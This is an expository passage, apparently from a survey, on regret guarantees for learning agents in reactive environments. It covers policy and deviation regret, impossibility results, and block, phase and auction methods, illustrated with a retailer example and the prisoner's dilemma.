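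If the retailer switches to the large rule today, she will earn 5 a day for a year and 30 a day afterwards. At 5% interest, this is worth the same as earning 28.78 every day. The figure depends on her history so far and on how customers respond from now on. If they took more than about eighteen years to come back, switching would not be worthwhile. If they never came back, the large rule would earn 5 a day and she should keep to the small one, but her policy regret would still grow by 15 a day.

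### What "after every history" should mean

When the retailer reconsiders her rule in the morning, her options are to continue or to follow a baseline from then on. She can't go back to her first day, and she can't stock 10 units without her customers noticing. The guarantee should therefore use the value of switching now:

U(h) ≥ max_i V_i(h) − ε for every history h.

Here V_i(h) is the expected normalised future reward from following baseline i after history h, with the environment reacting to the baseline's actions, and U(h) is the agent's expected future reward if it continues as it is. Including the environment's reactions also fits the analogy with subgame perfection, where a player who deviates after some history must expect the other players to respond.

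Switching to a baseline on the first morning is the same as following it from the start, because there is no history yet. The guarantee therefore includes a discounted form of policy regret on that morning. In the freezing example, the agent violates the guarantee on day 1 and satisfies it on every later day, when the weather is random and the agent's actions make no difference. An agent may have no regret once it is in a trap, but the guarantee also applies on the morning before it fell in.

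### Deviation regret

Researchers in game theory and reinforcement learning have developed ways to evaluate an agent on the situations it actually encounters. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (2020) calls a learner "hindsight rational" for a set of deviations if it has no regret for any of them, given the play that occurred. A deviation is a systematic change to the agent's policy, the simplest being to replace the policy with a fixed baseline. *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (Morrill, 2022) develops this into a standard of rationality based on the learner's own experience.

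The original setting is a game that people play repeatedly, such as poker. A deviation may change how the opponent responds later in the same hand, because the comparison uses the opponent's whole strategy for that hand. The deviation doesn't change the strategies the opponent uses in later hands.

Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to a single life without restarts. At each period they compare continuing with switching to the deviation, starting from the history the agent has reached, and they average the differences. Apart from scaling and a cut-off for very distant rewards, deviation regret against baseline i over T periods is

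(1/T) × [(V_i(h(1)) − U(h(1))) + … + (V_i(h(T)) − U(h(T)))],

where h(t) is the history before period t. An agent does well if this average goes to zero.

The averaging makes this much weaker than a guarantee that holds after every history. Suppose the retailer's lost customers never return. On the first morning she is 15 a day behind the large rule, or 30% of her profit range, but from the second morning on she is 10 a day ahead of it. After ten years, her deviation regret against the large rule is about −10 a day, and the first morning adds only 15/3,650, or about 0.004 a day, to that average.

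Elelimy and colleagues defend this leniency with a two-state example. Staying put gives a reward of 2 per period in the initial state and 1 in the other, moving between them carries a penalty of 10, and each reward counts half as much as the one before. Staying in the initial state forever gives a total of 4. But the agent doesn't know the rewards in advance and could miss much higher ones if it never moves, so it has to explore. Once it has moved, its best option is to stay there, for a total of 2. Policy regret includes the loss of the other 2, even though the agent had good reason to explore, while deviation regret leaves it out.

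Because of this leniency, as they acknowledge, deviation regret can't rank agents. One agent might choose an easy game at the outset and another a hard one, and each would be held to a different standard. An agent could have low deviation regret because it learned well or because it ruined its prospects early.

Estimating the measure is also difficult, because the agent has to guess what a baseline would have earned from histories at which the agent did something else. Elelimy and colleagues reweight each stretch of experience by how much more likely the baseline was than the agent to take the actions in it. They prove that the estimate converges if the agent always gives every action some minimum probability, but convergence can be too slow to be useful. If the retailer tosses a coin each day between stocking 5 and 10, she follows the large rule for thirty days in a row about once in a billion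 attempts, and the customers in the example need a year of it.

The comparison can be informative when a simulator supplies the missing rewards. Elelimy and colleagues trained a simulated swimming robot for 50 million steps without resetting it, using the standard algorithm PPO. In all ten runs, the robot learned for a while and then failed within about 20 million steps. They used saved copies of its earlier policies as baselines. After a failure, switching to the best saved copy would almost always have earned more reward, even from the robot's current position. A falling average reward would have shown that the robot had failed, but not that a better policy was still available.

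### Why no rule works in every reactive environment

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no algorithm can keep its policy regret low against every environment with unlimited memory. Suppose an agent's first action is y with probability p. On day 1, every action earns the full reward of 1. From day 2 on, the daily reward is 0 if the first action was y and 1 otherwise, whatever the agent does later. Over T days, the agent's expected loss is p(T − 1), while a baseline that starts with another action loses nothing. The agent's ordinary regret is zero, because all actions earn the same reward on any given day.

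The construction also rules out a low error bound for switching now, since on the first morning that comparison starts from the beginning. It becomes stronger if only the agent's least likely first choice leads to full reward. With n baselines and a choice by lottery, that choice has a probability of at most 1/n, so

ε ≥ δ(1 − 1/n).

For the daily retailer, this is about 50% with two baselines and 90% with ten. An agent that averages recommendations does even worse, because its first action is certain and the environment can penalize that action.

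Even a weak reaction can do lasting harm. *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games*, by Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, shows that no regret becomes unattainable as soon as at least one player is slightly responsive. In a slightly changed version of the construction, every later reward is 0.51 if the agent's first action, chosen from two, was right and 0.50 if it was wrong. Either action could be the right one, and an agent that can't tell which expects to lose at least 0.005 a period in one of those two cases. Unlike the earlier error bounds, this loss does not shrink as the agent becomes more patient. The loss is proportional to the size of the reaction, and here it is 0.25 a day for a shop with a profit range of 50.

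The harm doesn't have to be permanent. In another of Arora and colleagues' examples, the environment copies the calculations of EXP3, the bandit algorithm that scales up the rewards it sees, and sets each action's loss equal to the probability those calculations currently give it. When the agent runs EXP3, the probabilities even out, so with two actions it loses about 0.5 per period. If it had stuck to either action, the calculated probability of that action would have fallen, and the loss with it. EXP3 could lower its losses at any time by committing to one action, but both actions look equally bad based on the losses that occur.

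A guarantee can be impossible even when every mistake is reversible. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, studied two players, Alice and Bob, who earn 1 when they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Bob must be forgiving, meaning that whatever has happened, if Alice commits to an action for good, her long-run average reaches what it would have been had she played that action from the start. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that for any learning algorithm Alice uses, some forgiving Bob keeps her long-run average well below that of the best fixed action. With ten actions, the gap can be almost 0.32.

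Bob does this by repeatedly increasing how long Alice must stick to an action before he settles down. A simple learner can behave similarly without meaning any harm. Suppose Bob responds to whichever action Alice has played most often. If she has played action 1 for a hundred rounds, she must play action 2 for more than a hundred before he responds to it, and after a thousand rounds of action 1 she would need more than a thousand. Alice never knows whether an action is bad or she gave up on it too early. For a retailer who looks ahead twenty years on average, a partner who takes a century to respond is hardly different from one who never responds.

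Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, show that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds unless both the opponents and the policies on the agent's list have limited memory. According to *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026), the impossibility can be avoided by limiting the environment's memory or how far the environment drifts in response to the agent.

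### When the two kinds of regret conflict

In some environments, an agent can't keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low, so trying to do both as a precaution won't always work. The prisoner's dilemma shows why ordinary regret can be a poor guide. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting earns a player more whatever the other does. Under the tit-for-tat strategy, a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. In Liu and colleagues' version, two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 0.6 per round.

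Their ordinary regret nevertheless grows in every round, because defecting would have earned more against the other player's moves. Two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each. In the working paper behind their impossibility result, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2010) raised the same objection, that minimising regret can produce unrealistic behaviour because it ignores how opponents respond. They added that correcting the definition doesn't solve the problem, since the agent can't be sure of achieving low regret under the corrected definition.

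*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some environments with a memory of only two periods, no agent has both low ordinary regret and low policy regret. In the paper's example, if the agent's last two actions were the same, it gets a reward of 0.5 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If the last two actions differed, it gets 0 whatever it does.

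With exactly these payoffs, repeating the pattern A, A, B, B forever avoids the conflict. It earns 1 and 0 in turn, averaging 0.5, the same as repeating one action. On the history that occurred, either fixed action would have averaged only 0.375, so the agent has no regret of either kind. Reducing the payoff for a departure from 1 to 0.9 restores the conflict.

| Agent's pattern | Agent's average | Best fixed action on the history that occurred | Fixed action from the start | Ordinary regret per period | Policy regret per period |
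|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, … | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A, A, B, B, … | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| A, B, A, B, … | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Each departure now earns 0.9 and then 0, at least 0.1 less than two repetitions earn. An agent with low policy regret can therefore depart only rarely, so it spends nearly all its time repeating either A or B. Each time it repeats an action, the other would have earned 0.9 instead of 0.5. However the agent divides its time, one of the two fixed actions would have earned at least about 0.2 more per period than the agent did, on the history that occurred. An agent that alternates between A and B earns nothing but has no ordinary regret, because its own actions have made every alternative look equally bad.

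Arora and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms that react only slightly to recent moves. An agent that may face other kinds of environment has to decide which kind of regret matters, because low ordinary regret is no evidence that it is doing well if its actions affect its future.

### Signs that the environment reacts

Some effects of the agent's actions on its future are clear from how the problem works. Leftover stock, debts and wear on a machine all depend on the agent's earlier actions and affect its later results. Customers and competitors who can see what the agent does may also respond to it. If no such effect is obvious, the agent can check its records for signs that its past actions changed what happened later.

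*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) separates passive change, which happens regardless of past actions, from active change, which past actions cause. Under passive change, a policy's expected performance in the next period, given its performance now, doesn't depend on which policy the agent has been running. So if, all else equal, the large rule's logged profit tends to be higher after the retailer stocks 10 than after she stocks 5, her choices may be changing demand.

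Everything else is rarely equal, because a learning agent chooses according to recent rewards. The retailer moves towards the large rule when demand is rising, and demand may then keep rising on its own. A single change can also have several possible causes. In the example with the lost customers, the large rule's logged profit fell from 30 to 5 after her first day, but a competitor opening across the road could have caused the same drop.

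She can separate the two explanations by randomizing some of her choices. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) presents a test for effects that last longer than a chosen time. In a simple version for the shop, the retailer does the following.

1. Divide the coming months into blocks of equal length, and toss a coin before each block to decide whether to stock 5 or 10 throughout it.
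2. Group the blocks into pairs. In the second block of each pair, leave out the first m days and average a baseline's logged reward over the rest.
3. Subtract the average for pairs whose first block had a stock of 5 from the average for pairs whose first block had a stock of 10.
4. Redraw the coins for the first blocks many times on paper, leave everything else as it was, and recalculate the difference each time.

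If past stock stops mattering within m days, the difference under the real coin tosses should look like the differences under the redrawn ones. A real difference larger than 95% of the redrawn ones is therefore evidence that the effect lasts longer than m days. The retailer can start with a short m and increase it until the test no longer rejects m. The largest rejected m is a lower limit on how long the effect lasts, and the chance that she rejects any m that is long enough is at most 5%.

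A test that finds no effect doesn't show that the environment is passive. In Liu and Zhong's example, a ride-hailing company compares fares of $2 and $2.20 a mile over 20,000 requests. Each fare applies to a block of 1,000 requests, so the company chooses a fare at random only 20 times and could easily miss a moderate effect. The test also assumes that nobody reacts in advance, as riders might if the company announced a lower fare for the next block. Liu and Zhong have a separate test for such reactions.

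Short blocks can miss slow reactions. With monthly coin tosses, the retailer would almost never stock 10 for a whole year, so her lost customers would stay away throughout the experiment and the test would find no effect. Random choices also can't safely reveal a trap, because an agent that tries each action may fall into it. In the freezing example, only the first day matters, and the forecaster can't repeat it. The agent therefore needs a warning from elsewhere, such as from a person who already knows which actions to avoid.

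## Restoring a guarantee when the environment reacts within limits

In the examples that rule out a guarantee, the effects of the agent's actions last too long. A first action decides every later reward, or a partner takes longer and longer to respond. If these effects fade quickly enough, an agent can again do nearly as well as its best baseline, even when the comparison includes the environment's reactions to that baseline. How quickly they must fade depends on what else the agent can assume.

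### Holding one baseline for a block of periods

Suppose the reward in each period depends on the agent's actions in that period and the m periods before it, but not on its earlier actions. Arora and colleagues call such an environment m-memory-bounded. A penalty for switching actions is an example with m = 1, because it depends only on the current action and the previous one. The rewards may also change over time in any way.

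Their method gives an ordinary bandit algorithm, such as EXP3, low policy regret against baselines that each repeat one action.

1. Divide the run into blocks of b periods, with b larger than m.
2. At the start of each block, let the bandit algorithm choose a baseline, and follow it for the whole block.
3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average reward over the block, as if it were the reward of a single period.

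After the first m periods of a block, the environment responds exactly as if the agent had followed this baseline since the start of the run, because nothing older affects it. Only those m periods can misrepresent the baseline, by at most m units of reward per block, or mT/b over the run. The bandit algorithm makes T/b choices, so its own regret is at most C√(T/b) for some constant C. Each choice lasts b periods, which turns this into C√(Tb). An incomplete last block adds at most b, so

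policy regret ≤ C√(Tb) + mT/b + b.

Longer blocks reduce the second term and increase the first. A block length of order T^(1/3) makes both of them of order T^(2/3).

In a run of 1,000,000 periods with m = 1 and blocks of 100, the first two terms are each 10,000, leaving out constants, or 1% of the maximum reward per period. Without reactions, regret of order √T would be 1,000, or 0.1%. With EXP3's constants and two baselines, the figures are 4.3% with reactions and 0.3% without.

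An agent that knows m can discard the first m rewards of each block and choose the block length b based on m. The bound then grows with the cube root of m instead of in proportion to m + 1. For m = 30 in the same run, the bound is about 12.5% per period, compared with 66% when b is chosen without regard to m.

Arora and colleagues did not know in 2012 whether a better method existed. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) credits Dekel and colleagues (2014) with a lower limit of order T^(2/3) under bandit feedback, so the block method already has the best possible rate there. The retailer doesn't have full feedback even if she counts every customer, because she can't see how many would have come if she had stocked more last month.

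The bound helps only if the memory is short. In the shop whose lost customers return after a year of full shelves, demand depends on the last 365 stock levels, so m = 365. The policy regret bound for two baselines then falls to 10% per period only after about 24 million days, or 65,000 years, with each block lasting thirty years. If the retailer knew that lost customers return within a year if at all, and that nothing else changes, she could find out whether they return by stocking 10 units for 366 days. If they did not, the trial would cost her the equivalent of 0.49 a day over her whole future. The block method needs so much longer because it also protects her against rewards that change arbitrarily.

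### A block guarantee from every day on

The bound above counts from the first period, and EXP3 never discounts old rewards, so the agent may still do badly for years after a change. Replacing EXP3 with fixed share on estimated losses removes this weakness. Let the agent choose once per block and record each block's discounted average reward. With x = 1 − δ^b, the error bound against switching to a baseline now is approximately

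ε = √(2nx(ln(n/x) + 1)) + m/b + (1 − δ)b.

The square-root term is the earlier bandit bound for an agent that decides once per block. The term m/b accounts for the misleading start of each block, and the last term accounts for the rest of the block in progress when the retailer reconsiders.

For the daily retailer with two baselines and m = 1, the best block length is about ten days and the error bound is 31%, compared with 7.6% when the environment does not react. A memory of one week raises the bound to 57%. Longer horizons lower the bound, but slowly. Up to a logarithmic factor, it shrinks in proportion to the cube root of 1 − δ, just as regret per period shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of T.

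### Phases that keep getting longer

An agent that doesn't know how long the environment's memory is can lengthen its trials as it goes. Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo proposed this in *Combining Expert Advice in Reactive Environments* (2006), with their strategic experts algorithm. The agent follows one baseline for a whole phase, then updates that baseline's average reward. For the next phase, it usually chooses the baseline with the highest average so far, but occasionally picks one at random. Each new phase for a baseline is longer than that baseline's last, so phases eventually outlast any fixed delay.

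The longer phases let the agent learn that cooperation earns more than defection against a tit-for-tat player in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player earns 0.6 when both cooperate and 0.2 when both defect, and when only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns 0. If each phase lasts ten rounds and the agent changes its action between phases, a phase of defection earns 1 once and then 0.2 nine times, an average of 0.28. A phase of cooperation earns 0 once and then 0.6 nine times, an average of 0.54. An agent that compared the actions within single rounds would always prefer defection, because it earns more in that round whatever the other player does.

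The method works only if the environment is flexible. Arora and colleagues describe this as the assumption that, at any point in the game, the agent can estimate the true value of any constant action by repeating it for long enough. This excludes traps, and it excludes the partner who responds to the agent's most frequent action, because the time he needs to adjust to a new action grows with the length of the game.

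The result concerns the long-run average reward, and reaching that long run can take a very long time. In the simplest version, the k-th phase of a baseline lasts k days, so a phase of stocking 10 units would last a full year only after 183 years spent on that baseline. The agent also explores less and less often and averages each baseline's record over its entire past. The method therefore gives a retailer who discounts future rewards no error bound that holds from every day onward.

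### Known dynamics and arbitrary rewards

Sometimes the agent knows how its actions affect its situation but not what the rewards will be. Yu and colleagues model this case as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and they let the rewards vary arbitrarily. In their example, switching from one option to another takes a fixed number of periods, so the state includes the option the agent is switching to and how long it still has to wait.

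The baselines are all the stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. With 20 states and 2 actions, there are more than a million deterministic ones, too many to track one by one. Yu and colleagues' algorithm, Lazy FPL (for "follow the perturbed leader"), avoids tracking them individually by working in phases.

1. At the start of a phase, average all past rewards for each combination of state and action.
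2. Solve a linear program that finds the best long-run policy for these averages.
3. Follow that policy throughout the phase, with a little random noise added to the estimated values so that the behaviour doesn't change abruptly between phases.

Phase length grows roughly as the cube root of the phase number. In the first million periods there are about 39,000 phases, and the last one is about 34 periods long. The expected regret is of order T^(3/4), apart from a logarithm and an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. An earlier algorithm by Even-Dar and colleagues achieves regret of order √T by updating in every period. The explicit constants in Yu and colleagues' bound are large. With two states, two actions and a starting state whose influence shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every period, the bound is too large to be informative for roughly the first seven trillion periods.

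Yu and colleagues make two assumptions about the environment. The first is that under every stationary policy, the effect of the starting state fades exponentially, so a bad position is always temporary. The second is that the rewards don't react to the agent. To show that the second is necessary, they give an example in which the agent repeatedly goes left or right from a central state, and an opponent then puts the reward on the other side. The agent earns nothing, while always going to one side would have earned a constant amount per period with the same rewards.

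In ordinary prediction with expert advice, an agent can defend itself against such an opponent by choosing at random, because the opponent must set the rewards before seeing the agent's choice. Here, the agent's new position reveals its choice before the opponent sets the reward.

Regret in this setting accounts for the states a baseline would have visited, so it captures the known part of the environment's reaction, but it is still measured from the first period. Lazy FPL weights all past rewards equally, so it has the same problem as exponential weights when rain follows a long sunny spell.

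### Environments that forgive mistakes

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) drops the Markov model and requires only that mistakes can be repaired. It calls an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still reach the best possible long-run average. The shop is recoverable if its customers return after a year, but not if they never return.

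Being able to recover isn't enough if recovery takes too long. In one of their examples, action A always earns 1. Action B earns 2 if the agent's longest run of B exceeds the number of times it has taken A, and 0 otherwise. In some versions, the agent must also have taken A a minimum number of times before B can earn 2, and in another version B always earns 0. In the basic version, an agent that has taken A a thousand times can get the higher reward by taking B about a thousand times in a row. But it doesn't know whether B will ever earn 2. To succeed in every version where B can, it must repeatedly take B as many times in a row as it has taken A in total. If B always earns 0, this repeatedly lowers its average reward to 0.5 or less, when always taking A would have earned 1.

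Ryabko and Hutter therefore require the environment to be "value-stable", which means that after k bad actions, an agent that knows the environment can catch up with one that acted well throughout, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k. Suppose an agent climbs a ladder one rung at a time and is rewarded only on the bottom rung. If it can jump straight back down, the environment is value-stable. If it must climb down one rung at a time, n wasted steps up take another n steps to undo, so the environment is recoverable but not value-stable. The shop that wins its customers back within a year is value-stable because recovery takes at most a year, however many mistakes came before.

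Ryabko and Hutter prove that, for any countable list of value-stable environments, a single policy reaches the best long-run average reward in each of them.

1. Take the first environment on the list that fits the observations so far, and act optimally for it until the average reward is close to what it promises.
2. Pick another environment that promises more, and act optimally for that one.
3. Discard any environment whose promised reward fails to appear, and keep alternating with stricter tolerances.

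Exploration costs less and less on average because each return to good rewards is fast compared with the time already spent.

The theorem compares the agent with the optimal policy for the true environment, a much more demanding standard than a short list of baselines. But the agent's list of possible environments must include the true one, which brings back the problem of realizability. A countable list also can't include every possible sequence of demand, whereas regret bounds for environments that don't react cover them all. The theorem gives no rate, so it allows any finite number of bad years.

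Ryabko and Hutter also treat environments with traps. For these, they replace the best average with the best average still attainable after the worst possible history. Under a similar condition on the speed of recovery, some policy reaches at least this level in every environment on the list. In the shop whose lost customers never return, this level is the small rule's 15 a day instead of the 30 available on the first morning.

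### Baselines that take a limited time to assess

The limit can apply to the baselines instead of the environment. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) defines a policy's "reward averaging time" as the smallest number τ such that, from any history and for any T, the policy's expected average reward over the next T periods is within τ/T of its long-run average.

For the large rule in the shop with the one-year memory, τ is 182.5, because in the worst case the rule earns a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 for 365 days. An agent would have to follow it for five years before its average reward was sure to be within 0.1 of the long-run average. The small rule earns 15 a day whatever has happened, so its averaging time is 0.

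Because the definition covers every history, a policy's normalised future reward is always within (1 − δ)τ of its long-run average, even for someone who switches to it now. For the large rule, this bound is 2.5% of the reward range, which is consistent with the gap between its long-run profit of 30 and its value of 28.78 on the morning after the customers have left.

Dong and colleagues' agent does not need a model of the environment. It compresses its history into one of S agent states and keeps an estimate of future reward for each combination of agent state and action. It adds a bonus to combinations it has rarely tried, chooses the action with the highest estimate, and plans further ahead as it gains experience. With A actions, its regret over T periods against every policy with an averaging time of at most τ is of order

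(√(SA) + τ) T^(4/5) + SA T^(1/5) + τ^5 + ΔT,

apart from logarithmic factors. The distortion Δ measures how much the agent loses by compressing its history. It is the largest difference in an action's optimal future value between two histories that the agent treats as the same state, taken over all planning horizons of at least τ.

No term depends on the number of states in the environment. If Δ is zero, regret per period shrinks to zero; otherwise, a loss proportional to Δ remains. This generality comes with a slow rate. With τ = 182.5, the term τT^(4/5) alone stays above 10% of the reward range per period for about 20 quadrillion days.

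The agent can do much better than that, as Dong and colleagues show in a simulated service station. Each customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per period and slow service costs nothing, but slow service sometimes takes longer, and customers come less often if any of the last dozen had a long wait. Always serving fast earns the maximum of $0.50 per period. Two simpler agents, which estimate the value of faster service from current arrivals or from small experiments, never leave the slow mode. The learning agent's state records only whether a customer is present, not the station's reputation, but the agent still learns that its choices affect future arrivals and earns more than the two simpler agents.

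Dong and colleagues' agent learns from a single stream of experience, without restarts or a known end date. But the bound is on total regret since the first period, so average regret may be low even if the agent performs badly for a long stretch later.

### Opponents with a fixed way of responding

Nguyen-Tang and Arora give tax policy as one example of a reactive environment. A government sets its rates, and citizens respond, perhaps by moving away. They model such problems as Markov games, in which two players' actions jointly determine the next state. Every episode of the game has H steps and starts in the same state. The learner chooses a policy for each episode, and the opponent responds to the learner's current and recent policies.

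Limiting the opponent's memory is not enough on its own. If the opponent's way of responding can change between episodes, the number of episodes the learner needs can grow exponentially with episode length, even when the learner's past policies don't affect the opponent.

If the environment's way of responding is fixed, the learner could treat every policy as an option in a bandit problem, but there are far too many policies. With two actions, five states and four steps per episode, there are 2^20, or about a million, deterministic policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that the learner may have to try a constant fraction of them, because the environment can respond completely differently to two nearly identical policies.

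They remove this obstacle by assuming that the opponent is consistent, meaning that its response in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's recent policies do there. In the example with a million policies and an opponent that responds only to the current one, the learner then has 40 responses to estimate, one for each combination of step, state and action. Policy regret falls to order √T. If the opponent is only approximately consistent, with deviations of size ζ, the bound for opponents with longer memories gains a term proportional to ζT.

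If the opponent responds to the learner's last m policies, every change of policy uses up m − 1 episodes. The learner plays the new policy for those episodes without recording anything, then collects data on it for many more. It alternates between testing policies this way and discarding those that look poor, and the number of rounds grows only with log log T. The bound becomes large if the learner can reach some relevant state and action only rarely, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora don't know whether this is avoidable. Their algorithms also search the whole set of policies, which is impractical for large games.

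The √T rate is consistent with the T^(2/3) lower bound for the block method, because that bound applies when rewards can change arbitrarily over time as well as react. When the environment responds in a fixed way, whatever the learner finds out stays true, so the learner can switch rarely and needs few waiting periods.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* extends the √T rate to learners that can't see the state directly, using an algorithm that works in epochs. The result holds when small changes in the learner's policy cause only small changes in the response, a few successive observations reveal enough about the hidden state, and the learner's set of models includes the true one.

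1. Keep all models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one.
2. Choose the policy and model that together promise the highest reward.
3. Play this policy for m − 1 episodes without recording data, so that the opponent's response settles.
4. Continue for up to 2, 4, 8, … episodes, depending on the epoch, but stop as soon as the data refute the chosen model.

A run of a million episodes has room for only about twenty full-length epochs. Without the early stop, one overoptimistic choice could last for a constant fraction of the run. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on √T in general, even if the observations fully reveal the state and the opponent never reacts. The upper bound also holds for opponents with unlimited memory that fades geometrically.

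Both sets of results measure policy regret from the first episode. They suit problems with natural restarts, such as a sequence of separate negotiations, better than problems without them, such as running a shop where each day's state carries over to the next.

### Opponents that forget gradually

Liu and colleagues return to a single repeated game without episodes. Their "repeated policy regret" compares a player's total with that of the best alternative strategy, given how the opponents' strategies would respond to the changed play. The alternative may react to the opponents and change over time, unlike a constant action. They prove that this regret can grow in proportion to T unless three conditions hold.

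- The alternative strategy changes slowly. If it could change freely, it could guess every toss in a coin-guessing game correctly, while any player who faces a hostile opponent must expect to lose half the time.
- The alternative strategy doesn't remember everything. With a perfect memory, it could count the rounds and so make a different guess in each one without formally changing.
- The opponents don't remember everything either. In the example for this condition, an opponent either copies or reverses the player's first move and then repeats its own last move forever. The player can't tell in advance which it will be, and a wrong first move is permanent.

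After its initial moves, the opponent in the third example looks back only one round, but because it repeats itself, its moves carry information about the first move forever. The environment can therefore have a long memory even when each player has a short one.

Liu and colleagues rule this out with a stronger condition. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probabilities a player assigns to any action following each history may differ by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), for some γ below 1. With γ = 1/8, this factor is 1.14 for histories with nothing in common and 1.002 for histories that share the last two rounds.

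They give three algorithms. The first achieves low regret under the conditions above, but assumes that the player can solve a difficult optimisation problem with many local optima. The second avoids this problem by considering changes to the strategy in only one round at a time, so ordinary gradient steps are enough. Its guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. The third treats the last M rounds as the state of a Markov game. It keeps average regret below ε once T is of order V/ε⁴, where V is the total change over time in the opponents' strategies and the alternative strategy. The opponents must therefore change slowly too.

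Repeated policy regret explains why tit-for-tat is sensible, because it takes the opponent's retaliation into account. The best alternative is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 0.4 in total, however long the game lasts. Minimising ordinary regret would lead both players to defect and earn 0.2 per round instead of 0.6.

However, the algorithms' guarantees do not cover this example, because tit-for-tat can change the probability of an action from 0 to 1 after a single move, and the forgetting condition does not allow any history to do that. The third algorithm's condition is weaker and would allow a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes moves at random. In a separate experiment on the stag hunt, a game with a good and a poor equilibrium, two players using the second algorithm reached the good equilibrium more often.

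Tit-for-tat also shows that a strategy can meet a whole-run guarantee and still fall short after some histories. Suppose one player defects once by mistake, and both then follow tit-for-tat. They take turns defecting, and the other player earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. By cooperating from now on, this player would earn 0.6 in every round. A patient player who stays with tit-for-tat therefore earns about 0.1 less per round after that history, although the strategy has almost no regret when measured from the start of a game without mistakes.

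Liu and colleagues come closer to a guarantee that holds after every history by having all players repeat a fixed sequence of strategies. If every player has low repeated policy regret over that sequence, keeps exploring, and forgets old rounds, repeating the sequence forever gives an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium. After any history, no player can then gain much by switching to a slowly changing alternative. But the gain is a long-run average, so the result does not limit how much a player who discounts the future can lose over the next few years.

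The table sets these guarantees side by side. The rates leave out constants and logarithms.

| Source or method | Main assumption | Comparison | Rate | Start point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Rewards depend on the last m actions | Best constant action | T^(2/3) | First period |
| Blocks with fixed share | Same | Switching to a baseline now | Error bound of order (1 − δ)^(1/3) | Every period |
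| Strategic experts | Repeating an action reveals its value from any point | Best baseline's long-run average | Long-run result | First period |
| Yu and colleagues | Known state dynamics that forget the past; rewards don't react | Best stationary policy | T^(3/4) | First period |
| Ryabko and Hutter | Countable list of environments with fast recovery | Optimal policy | None given | Long-run average only |
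| Dong and colleagues | Comparison policies have a short averaging time | Best such policy | T^(4/5), plus ΔT | First period |
| Nguyen-Tang and Arora | Fixed, consistent response to the last m policies | Best deterministic policy | √T | First episode |
| *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret* | Fixed, smooth response; informative observations; true model included | Best policy in a given class | √T | First episode |
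| Liu and colleagues, third algorithm | Opponents explore, have limited memory and change slowly | Best slowly changing strategy | Average regret ε after about V/ε⁴ rounds | First round |

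## Comparing the agent with more than a fixed list of policies

A guarantee against a list of baselines is only as good as the best policy on the list. In the village with one customer a day, both the retailer's rules lose money, so staying close to the better one doesn't help much. She could lengthen the list, since under full feedback the error bound rises only slowly with the number of baselines. But each day she would have to work out what every rule on the list would have earned, which is impossible if the list includes every rule a computer could follow.

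Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, have proposed two alternatives. In the first, the agent tests an unlimited supply of rules, a few at a time. In the second, the agent uses an incomplete description of the environment and aims for the highest reward that the description guarantees.

### Hypotheses that promise a reward

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that faces a new set of options in each period and sees only the reward of the option it takes. They use hypotheses in place of baselines. In each period, a hypothesis recommends an option and predicts the reward from it, and this prediction is called a promise. The agent also chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get.

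The agent rejects a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis's promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. It tests a hypothesis by taking the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the reward minus the promise, summed over its tests.

Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a "boundedly rational inductive agent" for a possibly infinite list of hypotheses if it meets two conditions.

- **No overestimation.** The average of the agent's estimates minus its rewards, counted from the first period, is at most 0 in the limit.
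- **Coverage.** For each hypothesis, either the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or the record at the times of rejection falls without limit.

Each condition is easy to meet alone, because an agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates and one that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis. Meeting both is harder. If a hypothesis's promises always hold, its record never falls below 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some period on, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least as high as the promises, and in the long run its average reward must be at least as high as its average estimate.

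Without promises, a poor rule that the retailer tried only in busy weeks could have a higher average than a good rule it tried only in quiet weeks. A promise can be low in a quiet week and high in a busy one, so testing a rule at a bad time doesn't count against it in the record.

### An auction by hand

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet both conditions by running an auction.

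1. Open an account with a balance of 0 for each hypothesis.
2. In each period, set each hypothesis's bid to its promise, or to its balance if that is smaller.
3. Take the option that the highest bidder recommends, and use the winning bid as the agent's estimate.
4. Subtract the bid from the winner's account and add the reward. Then pay every account an allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) to hypothesis i in period t.

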